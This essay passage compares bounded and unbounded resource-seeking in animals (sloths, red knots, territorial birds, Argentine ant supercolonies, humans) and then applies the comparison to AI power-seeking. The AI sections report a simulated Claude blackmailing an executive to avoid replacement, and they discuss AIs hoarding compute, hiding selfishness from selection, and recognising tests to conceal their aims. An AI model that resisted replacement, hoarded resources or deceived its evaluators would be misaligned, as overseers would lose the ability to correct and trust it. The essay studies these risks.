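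These figures include sleep, which an animal may need no matter how much it wants to acquire. *The behaviour and activity budgets of two sympatric sloths* separates sleep from waking rest. One species was inactive for 85.5% of the time, but only 22.8% was waking rest. Some animals are also much more active. Migrating caribou are active about 80% of the time, and *Male blue wildebeest increase activity during the rut* reports that males were inactive for only about 1.2 hours a day over three months.

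Herbers (1981), in *Time resources and laziness in animals*, suggested that an animal might control its feeding the way a thermostat controls heating, looking for food when it feels hungry and stopping when it is full. An animal that follows this rule would have a bounded motive to seek food, and in Herbers's model it often spends less than half its time looking for it.

Some animals look lazy even though they haven't had enough to eat. The sand scorpion of the Mojave Desert stands still because it hunts by feeling the footsteps of insects. Polar bears lie around beside Hudson Bay in autumn because they can't reach the seals until the water freezes.

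The biologist Paul Sherman objects more generally that natural selection acts on animals even when they rest, so their rest should serve some purpose. But this is an ultimate explanation, one about why the behavior evolved. If resting after a meal saves energy, selection may have produced animals that lose interest in food once they have eaten, and those animals really do want no more for the moment.

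#### Cold, fear and full stomachs

*Energy-safety trade-offs differ between winter-adapted species of prey* tested how far energy and danger explain inactivity in hares and porcupines. The researchers predicted how long each animal would have to be active to balance its energy budget. When it was so cold that the animals needed extra energy to keep warm, both species were less active than predicted. They saved energy instead of looking for more food, which suggests that foraging wasn't worth the effort. In milder weather, the hares' activity varied with conditions linked to the risk of predators, but none of the measured conditions explained the porcupines' activity.

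Danger explains some of the time animals spend resting, but probably not all of it. Jeschke points out that some animals have no predators and many others can tell when one is near.

Digestion may be a more common reason to stop feeding. In Jeschke's model, an animal has spare time if food is more abundant than

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{a(c-b)}$$

Here a is the area the animal searches successfully per minute, b is the time it takes to catch and eat one item, and c is the time to digest one. A red knot, a wading bird, takes about 0.01 minutes to catch and eat a mussel and 0.5 minutes to digest it. With a at 0.16 square metres, the threshold is 13 mussels per square metre, and the knots' feeding grounds have between 10 and 5,000. If mussels were unlimited, a knot could fill its gut in 2% of its feeding time.

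A bigger gut would let an animal eat more, but would also use more energy. Jeschke suggests that selection fits gut size to the hardest times, when food is scarce or the animal has young to feed. In easier times, the gut is then too small to digest all the available food.

A bird with a full gut can't eat more, but it can still store food or enlarge its territory. If it wanted as much as possible of every useful resource, we would expect it to spend more of its spare time doing these things. Resting after a meal is therefore some evidence that its desire for resources is limited, but the evidence is weak because storing food and fighting rivals also take energy.

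Animals may also be full less often than Jeschke's estimate of 88% suggests. Coblentz and Novak (2023), in *Predator feeding rates may often be unsaturated under typical prey densities*, combined 2,152 measurements of how predators' feeding rises with the amount of prey. They estimated how common the prey would be in the wild from its body weight, then calculated

$$I = \frac{ahR}{1+ahR}$$

where a is how fast the predator searches, h is the time it needs to process each item of prey, and R is the density of prey. The index I is the share of its potential catch that a predator loses because processing takes time. At typical densities, half the values were below 0.06. A predator with an index of 0.06 would catch 89% more if its prey doubled, so it has not reached the limit of what it can eat.

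The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Coblentz and Novak used mostly laboratory experiments on cold-blooded animals, while Jeschke studied wild birds and mammals. Jeschke also asked whether predators met their energy needs, not whether they ate as much as they could. Wolves met theirs in 37 of 38 cases, but they could have done so while eating less than their maximum.

A full stomach may be a poor sign that a herbivore has enough. Jeschke and Tollrian (2005), in *Predicting herbivore feeding times*, compared the feeding times of 19 species with the time each needed to become full. Jeschke later noted that herbivores usually fill up in the wild but may not have time to find the best food.

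A species could still expand even if every animal in it had as much food as it wanted. A lioness that rests for most of the day can raise cubs, and if most of them survived, there would soon be far more lions. To explain why a species stops expanding, we also need to consider what limits births and survival.

### How competition keeps a population small

Climate and geography set some of the limits on a species' range. Red-sided garter snakes in northern Manitoba survive the winter by crowding, about 10,000 together, into limestone caverns below the frozen soil. They presumably can't live far from such a cavern, however many frogs there are to eat. Predators, disease and competition between its own members can also keep a species rare, even where the climate suits it.

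López-Sepulcre and Kokko (2005), in *Territorial Defense, Territory Size, and Population Regulation*, modelled how competition for territory affects the size of a population. An owner's rate of reproduction depends on the size of its territory, T:

$$R(T) = a\left(1-e^{-b(T-1)}\right)$$

The smallest territory on which an animal can breed has a size of 1. The constant a is the highest possible rate of reproduction, and b determines how quickly extra space stops helping. Defending the territory raises the owner's death rate:

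$$\mu = e^{\gamma d}$$

Here d is the owner's effort in defence, and γ is how dangerous that effort is. An owner that puts in 20% more effort than its neighbours gets a 20% larger territory. Selection therefore favours more defence until the extra risk of death outweighs the benefit of extra space.

In one example, a is 4, b is 0.2 and γ is 0.3. Defence settles at an effort of 2.67, which gives a death rate of 2.23. Births match deaths when each owner has 5.07 units of space, so a habitat of 1,000 units supports 197 owners. If the animals shared the space equally and didn't defend it, their death rate would be 1. Births would then match deaths at 2.44 units each, so the same habitat would support 410 animals.

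Territorial defence roughly halves this population, although no animal is trying to keep numbers down. Each owner defends the amount of space that is best for itself, but this leaves less room for others, and the owners die younger. Competing harder for a resource can therefore make a species less numerous. But if the animals breed quickly and defence is fairly safe, a territorial population can be larger than one that shares equally.

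The model also explains why territories shrink in some crowded populations, as songbirds' territories did in New Hampshire, but not in others. When animals breed quickly or need little space, owners defend a fixed minimum area and the rest become "floaters", adults without a territory that wait for a vacancy. Floaters are a clear case of bounded capability, because they start breeding when an owner's death frees a territory.

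Competition like this can continue even when a species is close to extinction. In the late 1980s there were just over 20 Seychelles magpie robins in the world. López-Sepulcre and Kokko describe how several of them spent their time harassing the pairs in the best habitat instead of trying to breed.

### What happened when ants escaped their rivals

If competition between neighbours holds a species back, removing that competition should let the species spread. Argentine ants provide a natural experiment. People accidentally carried them out of South America more than 100 years ago, and the ants have since invaded regions with a Mediterranean climate around the world.

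For *Evolution of supercolonies*, Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) collected ants from 33 places along 6,000 km of coast between Italy and the Atlantic side of Spain. They put one worker from each of two places in a small vial and watched for ten minutes. In 98% of trials, the ants either fought fiercely or showed no hostility.

The ants fell into two "supercolonies", huge networks of nests whose members don't fight one another. One included three of the places, all in eastern Spain, and the other included the remaining 30. Ants from the same supercolony never fought, even when they came from opposite ends of the coast. Encounters between ants from different supercolonies were fatal in 98% of trials.

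The larger supercolony seems to extend well beyond Europe. *The global expansion of a single ant supercolony* (Van Wilgenburg and colleagues, 2010) reports that ants from the main supercolonies in Europe, North America, Asia, Hawaii, New Zealand and Australia accepted one another as if from the same colony. But they attacked ants from South Africa and from smaller colonies in Hawaii and California.

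Peace between nests helps the ants spread because workers that would otherwise defend borders can gather food. The ants then reach densities at which they can drive out other species. ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution* reports that there can be a nest in every square metre. Young queens usually mate in their own nest and walk to others nearby, so the ants have relied on people to carry them farther, for example in ships' cargo.

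#### Did the ants change?

Biologists first thought that the ants had become more peaceful after leaving South America. One explanation was that only a few ants had founded the new populations. If these founders all carried the same genes for the chemical signals that ants use to recognise their colony, their descendants would treat one another as nestmates.

Giraud and colleagues found that the European ants had lost only about 28% of the genetic variety in a South American population, so at least 6 to 13 mated queens must have brought the rest. They proposed instead that selection had removed rare recognition signals. In a crowded new habitat, a colony with a common signal has fewer neighbours to fight, so it grows faster than one with a rare signal.

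Both explanations assume that the ants' social life changed, but it may not have. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, found supercolonies in Argentina too. These were only 25 to 500 metres across, but the nestmates in them were no more closely related than those abroad. Giraud and Keller took part in this study, which rejected their earlier explanation and attributed the enormous supercolonies abroad to conditions that let them grow.

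In Argentina, supercolonies have rivals all around them. Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range*, compared samples from 1999 and 2005 and estimated that others replace about a third of the supercolonies each year. An ant in Spain may therefore behave much as its ancestors did, cooperating with ants that have the right signal and attacking those that don't, but it meets far fewer ants to attack.

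The colony seems to have gained easy access to more resources when its rivals disappeared. It grew until it was thousands of times longer than any in the Argentine study, apparently without any change in what the ants were trying to do. A supercolony can grow this way without any ant wanting it to be larger or knowing that it belongs to one.

When the ants left South America, they escaped their rivals and probably their parasites too. *The Evolution of Invasiveness in Garden Ants* suggests that in another invasive species, human transport and escape from parasites were enough to turn small supercolonies into huge ones. A change of diet seems less important, at least for Argentine ants. In a field experiment described in *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, giving rival colonies the same food did not make them significantly less aggressive.

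An ant species can also form supercolonies on its native continent. In natural habitats, the odorous house ant of North America usually lives in a single small nest with one queen, but in cities it forms large supercolonies (Buczkowski, Wang and Craig, 2023, *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants*).

#### When the ants disappear

Some invasions have not lasted. Researchers revisited 150 sites in New Zealand where people had recorded Argentine ants and found the ants gone from 40% of them. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* reports that many of the surviving populations had shrunk from nests covering several hectares to one or two nests. The average colony lasted about 14 years, according to Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don’t last in New Zealand*.

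These disappearances may be less dramatic than they seem. Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* argues that surveys have a 50–60% chance of finding the ants, and that pest control had removed some of them. At that rate, a single survey would miss the ants at 40–50% of sites even if they were still at every one. Missed nests can't easily explain why the populations researchers did find had become so small, although pest control might.

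*Booms, busts and population collapses in invasive ants* (Lester and Gruber, 2016) reports collapses or large declines in nearly all the major invasive ant species, including outside New Zealand. Disease is a plausible cause, especially where the ants are genetically similar, but researchers have often blamed it without direct evidence.

Argentine ants may also run out of prey. At the edge of an invasion they eat many other animals, but prey makes up less of their diet the longer they occupy a place. This suggests that they use up a resource they depend on and cannot stop in time.

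Pedersen and colleagues predict another weakness. A genetic trait that makes more larvae develop into queens instead of workers could spread through a supercolony, even though the colony needs workers. In Argentina, healthier rivals would soon replace a colony with too few workers. Abroad, where a supercolony has few rivals, the trait could spread much further before anything stopped it.

### Do humans want more, or can they just get more?

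Humans have expanded far more than any other large animal. *Circling the drain* estimates that in 2015 people made up 23% of the total weight of land vertebrates, domesticated animals 76%, and wildlife about 1%. These figures exclude birds and amphibians, so they mostly describe mammals.

The total has also grown, from about 300 million tons 11,000 years ago to 1,850 million tons on the same estimate. Another widely cited estimate is that the weight of large land mammals, including people, has grown 4.5-fold since before humans caused mass extinctions. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the early figures are very uncertain, so both increases may be wrong by a wide margin. Still, people have clearly done more than replace wild animals, because they have also used farming to produce food for many more large mammals than before.

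There were roughly 4 million people 11,000 years ago and there are more than 8 billion now, a 2,000-fold increase. This required very little growth in each generation. If a generation lasts 25 years, couples needed to raise an average of only about 2.03 children who survived to have children of their own. Since 1700, when there were about 600 million people, the average has been about 2.4. Parents who simply wanted a family could have produced this growth without any desire to expand the population.

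Technology removed many of the constraints for people. Clothes and fire let them live in cold places, farming produced more food from the same land, and medicine kept more children alive. Livestock now occupy more than a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and turn grass that people can't digest into meat and milk. Vehicles let people travel much farther. Measured as total body weight multiplied by distance traveled, human movement exceeds that of all other land animals combined, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*.

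No one person could have invented all this. People learn techniques from earlier generations and improve them, a process called cumulative culture. A farmer can start with cattle that others bred over thousands of years. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but their techniques build up much less. People also benefit from large-scale cooperation. The Ngogo males treated unfamiliar males as enemies, while a port depends on strangers trading without fighting. Argentine ants also cooperate with ants they have never met, but they do so by recognising a signal, whereas people rely on things like trust, laws and money.

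It is therefore hard to separate what humans want from what they can do. People may cooperate on this scale partly because they like to teach, want to be respected and can tolerate strangers. If other primates have weaker versions of these motives, the difference in motives helped to make humans more capable, though none of these motives is a desire for unlimited resources.

Other primates also reproduce faster when they get more food or land, as the crop-feeding baboons and the Ngogo chimpanzees did. With human technology, they might have expanded too.

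Human history is better evidence that a species' expansion depends mostly on its means. The foragers of 11,000 years ago were already modern humans, with basic drives probably much like ours. People's wants may have changed somewhat since then, especially once they could store wealth and pass it on, but their tools and numbers have changed far more.

People also don't always have more children when they can feed more. In many rich countries, couples now have fewer than two children on average, although they have far more food and better medicine than their ancestors did. Some want only one or two, while others would like more but can't afford the housing or take the time away from work. These countries' populations can shrink even while each person keeps acquiring more resources.

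## What follows for artificial agents with mixed, learned motives?

Humans spread across the world with drives that natural selection had given their ancestors. Researchers disagree about whether lacking such an evolutionary history makes artificial agents less likely to seek power.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence is only the ability to use knowledge to pursue a goal, and doesn't supply the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and our primate ancestors also gained by dominating one another. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent too, but they live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun conclude that they don't need instincts to survive or dominate.

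*The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) describes the evolved mind as a bundle of specialised programs, each good at one kind of problem and bad at others. These programs can conflict, as when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, terrified of falling but needing to keep moving to reach safety. He thought that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AI because human minds evolved to deal with them.

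These arguments count against the idea that intelligence alone produces an urge to dominate. They don't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which seeks money only because money would help it win. Tooby's reassurance is also out of date. He wrote that the AI systems of 2015 barely had motives and could take few actions, and that it would be "insane" to build strongly motivated ones that could act freely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how developers now put language models inside systems that make and carry out plans.

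### Breeding dogs and breeding machines

AI systems may be going through their own kind of selection. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, their differences affect how many successors they leave, and those successors resemble them. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers copy the features of successful systems and drop the rest. Because selection among animals so often favours selfishness, Hendrycks expects competition among AI systems to favour it too.

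The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems meet the three conditions, but argue that the result depends on who does the selecting. People control the reproduction of domestic animals. Dog breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds became meek. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. The danger would come if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time.

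Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich point out. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. A less obvious problem is that breeding can have unintended effects. People who selected Labradors for being easy to train seem to have accidentally made them hungrier.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose that 1% of the agents in use hoard computing power and so finish 2% more tasks than the others, and that businesses copy agents in proportion to the tasks they finish. After about 230 rounds of copying, half the agents will be hoarders, although nobody wanted that. But if businesses also catch and scrap 3% of the hoarders in each round, hoarding becomes rarer. So whether hoarding spreads depends partly on how well people can detect it.

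An AI that understood how people were selecting AIs might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is nearly circular, because an AI would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide its selfishness. But selfishness could first arise as a side effect, as the Labradors' appetite seems to have.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it is as intelligent as a person, just as bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics without any intelligence. Boudry, who discusses their paper in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

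### Why most random goals favour staying switched on

The case for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on selection of any kind. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of it into mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function determines how much reward it gets in each. A state gives the agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions:

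$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here, s is the agent's current state, and R(s) is the reward for being there. V*_R(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which is between 0 and 1. E_R is an average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

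Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, because the larger of the two rewards is 2/3 on average. With nine states its power is 0.9, and with ten it is about 0.91, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

The main theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of options. If the first set contains a copy of the second, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles will favour the first action as the second.

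The theorem applies to shutdown because being switched off is typically a single state that the agent can't leave. If an agent cares only about where it ends up, and staying on would let it settle in any of nine other states, then nine out of ten random reward functions make staying on the better choice.

The original theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly, but Turner (2022) extended it to many other ways of making decisions. More seriously, real agents don't get their goals at random. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if someone swapped the two numbers, but his values aren't just luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle the numbers that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

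If a hamster's preferences were shuffled at random, it would in many cases starve beside a full dish. But natural selection shaped the hamster's preferences and training shapes an AI's, and neither process sets preferences at random.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. Once there, the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and the agent could settle in nine others outside it, 91% of random reward functions favour Dreamland. If the agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, however, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument about shutdown has the same weakness.

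### When is power worth having?

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. He defines gaining power as becoming able to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to make them more or less likely. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position improves the agent's chances of success whatever its goal, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and even take a small risk to get it.

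But most real choices close off some options while opening others, and then which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants, so no general ranking is possible. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose A, because it can then avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose B, which raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2.

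This problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because no other position could serve its goals better. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI that could realistically take over the world than about one with many powerful rivals. Among rivals, seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet life. An alpha baboon is in a similar position, since ranking second might be almost as good for it.

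An agent might also dislike seeking power, even when power would help it. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to want it. But we do know that language models learn from human writing, and most people don't want to rule the world.

Boudry, writing for Human Progress, argues that AI need not have the lasting goals that make survival useful. A designer can give it goals that apply only while it is running and only until someone changes its instructions. A chess program that is about to win, for example, doesn't resist being switched off. But the program has no way to resist, so we can't tell from this example whether its motives are limited or only its capabilities.

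Boudry also claims that today's language models are "completely indifferent" to shutdown. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. Boudry explains this as role-play, arguing that the scenario strongly suggested blackmail and the model continued the story as a scheming human would. The claim of indifference is too strong, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that AI systems have shown in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Boudry still thinks such role-play is a good reason not to give AI agents free access to people's emails and bank accounts.

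### One goal or many?

Amodei rejects the view that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thinks this view relies on a hidden assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal. Models first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, and he believes they pick up many humanlike motives, or "personas", in the process. Later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal.

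If he is right, a language model is more like an animal with a bundle of drives than like Omohundro's chess robot. It might still seek power. Amodei suggests that a model could pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they might achieve as one.

A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on LessWrong, replied that single-mindedness is a conclusion of the pessimists' argument and not a hidden assumption. An agent with several goals may still spend almost everything on the one that takes longest to satisfy. For illustration, suppose that an agent divides its resources between two goals so as to maximise

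$$U = \left(1 - e^{-x}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-y/100}\right)$$

Here x and y are the amounts the agent spends on the first and second goals. Each goal can add at most 1 to the total, but the second needs about 100 times as much to get equally close to that limit. An agent with 5 units should spend 4.6 on the first goal and 0.4 on the second, but with 1,000 units it should spend about 14 on the first and 986 on the second. Someone who saw it only when it had 5 units would wrongly expect it to spend most of the 1,000 on the first goal.

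Fourteen units satisfy the first goal almost completely, and the agent neglects only what appears in neither goal. It would behave differently if every goal had a point beyond which more was worthless, like the set points in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, because it would then have no use for the remaining resources. It would also behave differently if one goal was to leave other people's property alone. A goal like this keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank, however slowly his desire for money levels off. So an agent with many goals is moderate only if at least one goal counts against taking more, or if every goal can be fully satisfied.

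The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that the danger depends on how an AI gets its abilities. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless, but that an AI that searches for whatever action best achieves an objective will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. For such an AI, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Humans also search for effective actions, but evolution gave them social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes therefore sees evolution as one reason people are not more ruthless, whereas Zador and LeCun see it as the source of the urge to dominate.

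Byrnes expects superintelligence to need this kind of search because he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. But a commenter on his essay suggested that a model could learn to pursue ends effectively while keeping the humanlike motives it started with. A growing share of language models' training already uses rewards, and in January 2026 Amodei reported that the models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. It is still unclear how much reward training a model can go through before its humanlike motives change.

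### How an AI might come to value power for itself

Shard theory tries to explain how rewards shape motives in both people and AI. It holds that learning produces a collection of desires that become active in different situations, rather than one overall goal. Quintin Pope, one of its leading researchers, told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that a system's goal need not be the thing its training measured. GPT-4 was trained to predict text, but Pope doesn't think its goal is accurate prediction. Similarly, natural selection favors fitness in animals, but fitness need not be what they want.

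Pope compares AI training to learning within a human lifetime rather than to evolution. He thinks the genome gives the cortex a starting structure but specifies little of its behaviour. The brain then learns mainly by predicting what it will sense next, with some help from rewards, and language models learn in a similar way. His account may understate how much animals inherit, since Labradors can inherit a stronger appetite. But a language model inherits no appetites from ancestors that had to eat, so his account may fit language models better than animals.

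Turner, who posts on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, sees "a decent chance" that this kind of learning will lead an AI to seek power for its own sake and not just for the user's benefit. People want AI to complete tasks reliably on its own, and many tasks involve gaining some form of power, such as a larger budget or access to another computer. Each time the AI succeeds, training reinforces the steps it took, including those that gained it power.

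The ravens may have come to like bottle caps in the same way, and the effect should be stronger for a general-purpose resource. Suppose an agent practises ten kinds of task equally often. Each kind needs its own tool, but all of them need computing power. The tools and computing power start with no value to the agent, and each success closes 2% of the gap between the value of whatever the agent used and the value of the reward. After 100 successes, computing power has 87% of the reward's value, and each tool has only 18%.

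Selection could have produced a drive for rank by a similar process. If high-ranking animals kept getting more food and mates, then animals that valued rank for its own sake would have left more offspring. But nobody has clearly shown that any animal wants rank for its own sake, and Turner's suggestion is also a prediction. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests did learn an attraction to a means, though keys are a much narrower resource than power.

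Experimenters could give an AI a task for which extra access is clearly useless and see whether it takes the access anyway. If it does, they could measure how much reward it would give up for more access, as Deaner and colleagues did with monkeys and juice. An agent that seeks power only for its task should not give up any reward for access that doesn't help with the task.

### What carries over from animals

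Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it has never favoured squirrels for leaving cones on the tree. A designer can reward an artificial agent for anything measurable, including no longer gathering resources.

Still, designers often measure the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for having few dry ones in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and when its surroundings changed, it destroyed the forest. This second failure closely resembles evolutionary mismatch.

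Thorstad doubts that a model trained on most of human knowledge would make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused. But an answer in a conversation is a little like an answer in the survey about ideal lives, because it requires no actual sacrifice. The model may act differently when it has a task to finish.

An AI also has no equivalent of the regained weight that stops a rat or the full gut that stops a red knot, so its limits have to come from its task, its training or the people in charge of it. If it never has more than it can use during training, it gets no practice at stopping, just as a squirrel gets none when its harvest always ends in September.

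Designers could set a limit directly, such as a budget or a deadline. A limit on the goal alone may not be enough, as Bostrom's 32-paperclip example illustrates.

Another difference is that an AI with spare hardware can run another copy of itself. Extra resources may therefore stay useful to it for much longer than to a hummingbird, which can't use another flower once its stomach is full. Amodei expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, which could work separately or together. If they cooperated as readily as Argentine ants from the same supercolony, they could become very powerful as a group even if each copy were only trying to finish its own task.

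AI agents also face different dangers and rivals than animals do. An animal that seeks more food risks injury or meeting a predator, whereas an AI that seeks more access mainly risks people noticing and then retraining it or switching it off. A well-behaved agent may therefore still want more access but hold back because of that risk, like the hungry mouse hiding from the owl. An agent that has to write a report can have enough computing power, but if its job is to outdo another company's agent, the amount it needs depends on how much the other agent has.

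Developers can test which kind of limit applies by removing the constraint, as biologists did when they removed a great tit's neighbours. Such tests are far easier for developers. The researchers in the Yukon changed the contents of 24 squirrel larders, whereas a developer can run the same agent thousands of times, with and without an unguarded password. But unlike a squirrel, an AI may recognise the test and have a reason to hide what it wants. Amodei warns that problems may stay hidden in testing because models behave differently in different circumstances.
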